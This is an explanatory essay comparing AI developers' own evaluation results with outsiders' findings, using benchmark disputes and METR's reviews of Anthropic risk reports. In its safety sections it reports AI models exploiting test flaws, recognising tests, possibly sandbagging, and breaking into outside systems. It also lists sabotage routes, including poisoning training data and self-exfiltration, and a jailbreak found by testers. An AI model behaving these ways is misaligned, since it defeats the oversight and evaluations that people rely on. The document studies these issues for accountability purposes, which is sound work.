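The FDA often knew much earlier than doctors who relied on journals. It knew about the three VIGOR heart attacks before the paper came out, and an FDA officer dismissed Study 329 a year after publication. The agency also never let Roche claim on Tamiflu's American label that the drug prevents serious complications of flu. Doctors who relied on journals missed all of this, even though some of it was on a public website. In the Alzheimer's trials, however, the FDA received an analysis that made the deaths look less worrying than Merck's own figures did.

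## AI developers' own test results compared with outsiders' results

Turner and colleagues could measure publication bias in antidepressant trials because the FDA held a complete list of them, but nobody outside an AI company has a complete list of its tests. However, outsiders can often repeat a developer's test on the same model within days, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years and many patients. If developers' scores were consistently better than outsiders' for the same model on the same test, that would resemble the funder effect in drug trials.

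Such gaps do turn up. They are hard to interpret, because two honest testers can also get quite different scores.

### One model, many scores

Testers have some choices to make even with a simple benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and the popular programs for running it all word the instructions differently. When Epoch AI tried different wordings and settings on one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeating the test with the same settings produced about as much variation, so the wording probably had little effect.

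The surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, matters far more when a model has to carry out a long task. It gives the model tools and keeps track of what the model has done. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Testers also sometimes leave tasks out. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems because of technical trouble. If a model would have failed the other 23, a score of 70% on the 477 would fall to about 67% on all 500.

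The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A larger computing budget can also raise scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

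Testers also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A model that refuses a hacking task is scored as failing it, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model refused or was unable to do the task. Testers must also have the answers graded, often by another model. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that a small grading model could agree with a much stronger one on nearly four-fifths of answers and still under-report successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) more than twentyfold.

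A tester can use each of these choices to push a score in either direction.

| Choice | To make a model look capable | To make a model look safe |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Test the strongest version, even if customers cannot buy it | Test a version with stricter safeguards than the one on sale |
| Surrounding software | Provide good tools and a memory | Use a bare chat window |
| Attempts and budget | Allow many attempts and count the best | Allow attackers only a few attempts |
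| Safeguards | Switch them off, so that the model refuses nothing | Leave them on, so that refusals hide what the model can do |
| Grading | Accept doubtful answers as correct | Overlook harmful answers |

Developers gain from high scores in mathematics and coding. On a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a low score is usually more convenient, since a high one may mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. A developer that exaggerates its model's abilities in mathematics and coding therefore has a reason to understate them on weapons tests. Evidence about capability scores can show how much discretion developers have over the results they report, but not whether their safety scores are too high or too low.

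### OpenAI paid for a benchmark and owned its problems

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had introduced the month before. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public did not learn that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until the day of the o3 announcement.

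Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was preparing so that it could test models independently. Epoch AI could publish results for any model but needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark's November launch and received permission before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. Epoch AI apologised for the late disclosure, explaining that a benchmark of this quality costs a lot and that it had approached several possible funders.

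A developer with the solutions could train its model on them, which would make the score meaningless. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them. None of these accounts offers evidence that OpenAI broke the promise.

Epoch AI later tested the version of o3 that customers could use, and it scored about 10%. BusinessGhana reports several innocent explanations for the lower score. Epoch AI used a later set of 290 problems instead of the earlier 180. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, said the released o3 was a different, smaller model than the one it had tested before the release. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released version for speed and real-world use. The 25% may well have been an honest score for a model that OpenAI's customers could not use.

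### Meta's specially tuned Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a rating similar to a chess rating. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Meta's launch text credited the rating to an "experimental chat version", but readers could easily miss what that meant. LMArena soon complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised to please human voters (both quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the customised model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The version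 that people could download ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o, according to AiNews.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not forbid customised entries. Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could still have been accurate for the model tested, but it was misleading to present the scores together as if they all came from one model.

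### Picking the best of 27 private versions

Meta had tested many other versions on the same site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million Arena contests with their own sampling of the site between January and March 2025. They traced 27 private versions to Meta and ten to Google, but found none from academic laboratories. LMArena publishes scores only for models that developers release, so a company could test 27 versions and make only one score public, as in the "best of five" problem from the theory of disclosure.

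How much a developer gains is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also entered two identical copies of a model on the real site. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

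LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, or fewer than two extra wins in a hundred, and says the effect shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap.

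They do overlap, but a developer that can keep whichever copy scores higher benefits from this kind of error. If 27 identical models each had a margin of about 20 points, the highest-scoring one would score roughly 20 points too high on average. LMArena is right that new votes would remove this error, but they would not remove the advantage of a version that suits the site's voters unusually well. LMArena considers it useful to help developers find their best models. That is reasonable if voters reliably prefer the most useful model, but the Llama 4 entry is a reason to doubt that they do.

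Access to the site's data is also an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the prompts and votes, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. Training a model on such data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related benchmark. LMArena replies that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

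Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models LMArena ranks, and LMArena depends on developers to supply models. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

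### Scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew it and republished it later that afternoon. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed, including scores for competing models. Some had changed back by the next evening.

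| Score on the launch page | First version | Republished version | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (share of false answers) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath stayed at 97.6%, so the changes briefly made its lead look larger. If the test had 41 problems, which would fit all of these FrontierMath percentages, Fable 5.1's drop of nearly ten points was only four problems. Other changes helped Astra's rivals. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points each on a health benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might reverse the change to the hacking score, because the higher score came from a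 reasoning level that customers could not buy.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so the page would show its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, saying that rerunning tests under different conditions is quick and good for marketing. They also said that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is more than chance.

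The choice of harness mattered more than any of these edits. OpenAI's page listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, as 99.99%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with its standard one. In a registered drug trial, readers could check which of the two measurements the sponsor had planned to report.

### What happens when outsiders repeat the tests

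These four episodes became news because something looked wrong, so they cannot show how often developers' scores are too high. A few researchers have compared larger sets of scores.

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models, each from a different developer, with its own measurements. The published score was higher for six of the eight, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Mistral's, one of the two that weren't higher, came from another tester whose result the company endorsed. For the other seven models, developers' scores averaged about one point higher than Epoch AI's. No single difference was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But its test could detect only gaps of roughly four to six points for any one model, so it would have missed a modest bias.

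SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a larger study by the research fellow Sam Donahue, found a larger gap. It compared 194 pairs of scores, each from a developer and an outsider who had tested the same model on the same benchmark. Developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval about 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

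This is the closest counterpart to medicine's funding comparisons, but it is rough. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model did much of the matching and only 15 benchmarks had enough data. An audit of the method found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. The same page calls a gap of 0.2 points "typical" of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0. Part of the gap may also come from developers using better harnesses. *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (gu-log, 2026) reports that OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 was 76.3% and Epoch AI's was 68%, and attributes the difference to the harness. A customer who uses the model with ordinary software might get results closer to the lower figure, so the gap could matter even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

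A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published for its V4 model, but V4 did better on DeepSeek's selection of tests than on CAISI's. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, claimed that its GLM-5.2 model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written. CAISI is not neutral between American and Chinese companies, but its DeepSeek results suggest that an accurate score can still mislead, much as a drug trial can pass every quality check even though the sponsor chose a weak comparator.

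Developers can similarly choose how to compare their models with rivals'. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight of the developers had rerun the rival models under a common set-up, while 22 had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. When scores are copied, a difference between them may reflect how the models were tested rather than the models themselves. Only eight of the reports included any test by an outside party.

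In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of 181 groups of results from several organisations, the scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues do not report whether developers' scores tended to be higher, and their 5% threshold does not account for chance variation. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test and developers gave none.

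### Safety tests

In the same collection, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, where models carry out tasks over many steps, but for only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure probably reflects what the collection contains, since many tests in system cards use private questions or unreleased versions that outsiders cannot obtain.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders, on subjects such as bias, harmful content, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial and declining on bias and environmental impact, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. The study measures how much each side reports and does not test whether developers'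 results look better than outsiders'. It also leaves out joint evaluations by developers and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because those mostly concern dangers outside the study's scope, such as biological weapons.

For those dangers, the public evidence is mostly a handful of separate tests. OpenAI's guide to outside evaluations describes three, and the results point in different directions:

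- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the harmful hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers had built a custom harness to strengthen the attack.
- METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about six hours.
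- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions. It still answered correctly, but it showed signs of suspecting a test in 52% of the samples.

In METR's case, closer scrutiny made the model look less capable, and so arguably less dangerous. Outside testing does not always make a model look more dangerous. But OpenAI picked these examples to illustrate advice on testing, so they are not a fair sample. None of them compares a developer's own safety score with an outsider's score on the same test.

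Developers rarely promise to have outsiders repeat their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's safety framework 25% on outside replication of its evaluations, because the company committed to outside testing only when it judged that a release needed it.

### Bad news that developers publish themselves

Developers do publish findings that make their models look bad. According to Kili Technology, Meta's April 2026 safety report on its Muse Spark model included Apollo Research's finding that the model recognised tests more often than any other Apollo had observed. Meta also reported that 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, and 2.0% of samples from its internal tests, included a statement by the model that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety score will be too good, so Meta gave readers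 a reason to distrust some of its own results.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and judged the behaviour misaligned. The UK AI Security Institute had found related misconduct in a separate test that July, and Anthropic later published its own analysis of that incident. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, by contrast, defended their papers on Vioxx and Study 329 for years after outsiders found serious omissions.

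This counts in the developers' favour, but it does not show that they publish all their bad results. Hiding a break-in at another organisation is risky because it can become known without the developer's help, whereas a disappointing score on a private test may never be known outside the company. Drug companies, too, published a few of their negative antidepressant trials accurately but left most unpublished.

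### Why medicine's evidence is much stronger

Cochrane's review of industry funding covered thousands of trials. Of the two AI studies that report whether developers' or outsiders' scores were higher, one covers eight models and the other covers 194 pairs of scores, and both mainly concern capability. Research on company funding in AI has mostly measured things other than differences in scores. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), for instance, is about citations and insularity. Bosten and Kleinberg relied on studies of medicine and nutrition to explain why conflicts of interest in language research should worry people.

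The five-point gap cannot be used to estimate a funder effect on safety, because it concerns scores that developers want to be high, and better harnesses could account for much of it. A developer that worked equally hard to bring out dangerous abilities would also score higher than outsiders on tests for them, making its safety evidence more cautious than theirs. If it tested for dangers half-heartedly, its evidence would be less cautious than theirs. Even medicine has little evidence on whether company funding affects how studies report harms, and no comparison of that kind seems to exist yet for frontier models.

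## Confidential evidence compared with published AI safety reports

Anyone with access to a model can check a developer's test score by repeating the test, but the developer's overall case that the model is safe is harder to check because the developer keeps much of the evidence private. Anthropic makes this case in risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how much risk its models pose. Since October 2025, it has let METR, the non-profit evaluator, read some of the private evidence behind these reports and publish an opinion of them.

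The closest thing in AI to comparing the FDA's files on antidepressants with the medical journals is a review by an outsider who has seen more of a company's evidence than the public has. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five such reviews up to November 2026. In the reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It was often less satisfied with Anthropic's argument for that conclusion, and in November 2026 it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds.

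### What a risk report argues

Anthropic's first report of this kind covered two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and dealt only with sabotage, which Anthropic defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. For example, a model might do safety research badly on purpose, plant hidden flaws in code, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself to computers outside the company. For each route, Anthropic named the factors that made it unlikely and estimated how strong they were.

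Anthropic also made three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The claims reinforce each other, since a model with dangerous goals is less of a threat if it is unreliable and easy to catch. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

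Anyone with the data from a drug trial can recalculate its result. An AI risk report is an argument, based on test results, staff judgment and inference, about an event that has not happened. A reviewer can accept its conclusion despite rejecting several steps, or find every step reasonable but still worry about a danger that nobody listed.

### The first review, October 2025

Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, a draft critique by one of its internal teams, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy in Opus 4. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on, but could not publish the answers. METR then asked follow-up questions, such as how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems and whether any employee had blown the whistle about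 the report.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about reasoning that a model does not write out before it acts, which monitors cannot read. METR thought it unlikely, but possible in theory, that Opus 4 would act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything suspicious. It also questioned Anthropic's view that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable than it is, since a misaligned model might hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity.

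An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR credited Anthropic with fixing many of the original problems. Outside review seems to have improved this report before the public saw it, much as a journal's referees can improve a paper.

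METR also compared the full text with the public version, and judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions and whether they affected the argument. The redactions removed details about how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data, how its models differed from each other, and how its internal research was going. METR thought the redactions were small and reasonable, and confirmed that the public version marked every one.

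The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment were passages explaining how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and the models before and after it. METR recommended a public summary of these passages, and Anthropic added a statement that it had shared with METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4. The final version did not include the estimate itself.

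### Right conclusion, weak argument

The March 2026 review covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR worried that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which suggested there could be more.

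METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence to use, but it came from the release whose safety was in question, so no developer has it when deciding whether to release a model.

In May, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR found the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of its criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. The survey had too few participants and its questions were not detailed enough. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

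Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and 19 say no and one leaves the question blank. Reporting 20 noes does no harm if the last employee would have said no, but if that employee would have said yes, perhaps after using the model more than anyone else, the company has lost the most informative answer in the survey. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made the error deliberately, but a reader who saw only its summary would have had little chance of finding it.

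METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It also pointed out that Anthropic's reasoning focused on full automation and missed that AI could greatly speed up research before then, which could also be dangerous.

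According to METR's updated review, the February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on private material, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to measure secrecy. A company may have to mark where it removed a paragraph, but the count misses any evidence that was never in the draft.

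### The August 2026 report and its private version

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its production software, and that AI had significantly sped up its research. It still rated the risk from automated research as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because its best tests were no longer adequate for its models.

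METR published two reviews of this report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check.

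The second review covered automated research, for which METR saw the private version of the report and much other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public and private wording differed.

| Source | How much faster | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Everyone |
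| The private version of the same report | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though it "seems plausible" that the true figure is above 2 | Anthropic and METR |
| METR's calculation from one of the indicators in the private version | 1.97 | Everyone, from November |

The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out most of the uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that the true figure was equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.4, a range centered just below two. The chance that it was above two would then be 44%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it presumably put the chance lower than that, but someone reading "not yet" would hardly have guessed that the judgment was so close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

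A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold, which has two conditions. The overall abilities of Anthropic's models must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

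METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed about how close the danger was, and the public version gave readers less reason to worry about this than the private version did.

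Anthropic has conflicting interests in reporting that its models have crossed a warning threshold. The admission would be awkward for a company that presents itself as careful, but fast progress appeals to investors, and Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Drug companies rarely face this conflict, because a drug that works well and does little harm pleases both regulators and shareholders.

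### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR published its own estimate on the same day as its November review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied its models free for the work.

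According to Brinsa, METR got better access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore had to trust the scores Anthropic gave it, whereas FDA statisticians analyse a drug trial's raw data themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised it.

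The main public evidence is an index, developed by Epoch AI and adapted by Anthropic, that combines many benchmark scores into one. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

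The comparison period could also make the speed-up look larger than it was, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

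Including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap in the spring of 2026 and then returned to its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. A researcher with only the public models would have had good reason to reach a more reassuring answer. This is a practical consequence of the model access gap, the difference between the models that a developer's staff can use or study and those that outsiders can.

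METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and called this figure substantially uncertain. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga describes it, compared research with AI's help to research without it. METR's central estimate of "about two" and Anthropic's of "less than two" can therefore both be right. The estimates also refer to different months, and AI was already helping somewhat during METR's comparison period, which would make its full contribution larger than 1.8.

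In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a model to finish training.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it a little less likely that expectations biased their conclusion. But the strongest evidence for that conclusion is missing from the public version.

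### What the redactions took away from readers

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

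Readers have only the benchmark analysis and METR's assurance that the other evidence supports its view. The benchmark analysis cannot settle the question by itself because its estimates range from almost no speed-up to nearly a tripling. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Withholding documents matters more when they are ambiguous, because an honest summary loses little if the evidence all points clearly in one direction. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. Another competent reader might have drawn a different conclusion from the same documents, but nobody outside the two organisations can find out.

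Confidentiality makes the forecast harder to check, as well as the estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A sceptic who expects a shortage of computing power to slow research soon therefore cannot see why METR disagreed.

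In October 2025, METR said that almost none of the redactions affected its assessment and that Anthropic's reasons for them were fair. In November 2026, most of the best evidence was missing from METR's published report, and Brinsa observes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. The two cases don't show a clear trend, because Anthropic was redacting its own report in 2025 and METR's in 2026, when it had also shown METR far more.

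Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says more generally that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

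This reason is stronger than it would be for most products. If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for building it could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But the same details are worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the redactions Anthropic would have made for safety alone. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but was willing to accept them so that the investigation could happen, and suggested that Congress ask for the full text.

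The redactions also did not suppress an unwelcome result. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November review, but METR still published the 1.97 calculation and its opinion about the warning threshold. In the Vioxx paper, by contrast, the three missing heart attacks made the drug look safer. METR's conclusion was published without most of its supporting evidence, which makes it harder for readers to judge but does not in itself mislead them.

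METR's criticism also came quickly, 12 weeks after the August report, whereas outsiders took five to 14 years to correct the record in the Vioxx, paroxetine and Tamiflu cases. Twelve weeks is still a long time if models are improving at twice their former rate, and Anthropic had newer models by the time METR gave its opinion of the July ones.

### Four agreements and no list of tests

METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk of catastrophe in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, so a gap between private and public evidence evidently does not mean that the published conclusion is false. But four verdicts are too few to count the way Turner and colleagues counted antidepressant trials. If a company reached the wrong conclusion one time in five, and METR always noticed, METR would still find no errors in four independent reviews about 41% of the time. These four reviews were not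 independent either, since they all covered one company and two covered the same model.

Turner and colleagues also had a complete list of the trials, whereas METR has no such list of Anthropic's safety tests. METR saw what Anthropic offered and what the company agreed to provide on request. Even with generous access, METR could not say what share of the tests had gone badly, or what share of the bad results Anthropic had published, without knowing how many tests there had been.

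The amount of work that METR does itself also varies. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. METR's name in a system card does not necessarily mean that METR repeated the developer's tests.

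METR has also studied the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. That is reassuring about those four companies, but they had all volunteered, and no Chinese developer took part.

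Anthropic may well be more open than most of its competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised it for including alarming information in the August report that it did not have to disclose, though he added that this assumed it was not leaving out the worst. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes, for example, a fault in the company's screening for chemical and biological dangers that it had failed to notice for eleven months. A company with more to hide would presumably be less likely to give METR access, so the evidence from companies that volunteer probably makes the industry look better than it is.

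Even so, readers cannot assume the worst of a developer that admits no outside reviewers. It might be hiding an alarming result, protecting its trade secrets, or avoiding the work of running the tests, and readers cannot tell which from METR's reviews of Anthropic.

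## Cases in which outside researchers lost access to AI models

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic agreed to show it private evidence. Most outside researchers have no such agreement, so they work with whatever models a developer sells or releases. The developer or a government can change or withdraw those models at any time.

The harm from losing access depends on what the researcher was using the model for. Someone who uses a model as a tool, to write code or search the literature, can switch to the next best model and work more slowly. But if the research is about the model itself, perhaps to find out whether it deceives its users, there is no real substitute, because results from another model may not apply to it.

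The cases below became public because somebody objected or a company announced them. Like the court documents about Vioxx, they show what can happen but not how often it happens. Most of the cases concern Anthropic, perhaps because it publishes unusually long accounts of its own restrictions.

### The limits that Fable 5's users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for requests on risky subjects. If a request seemed to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

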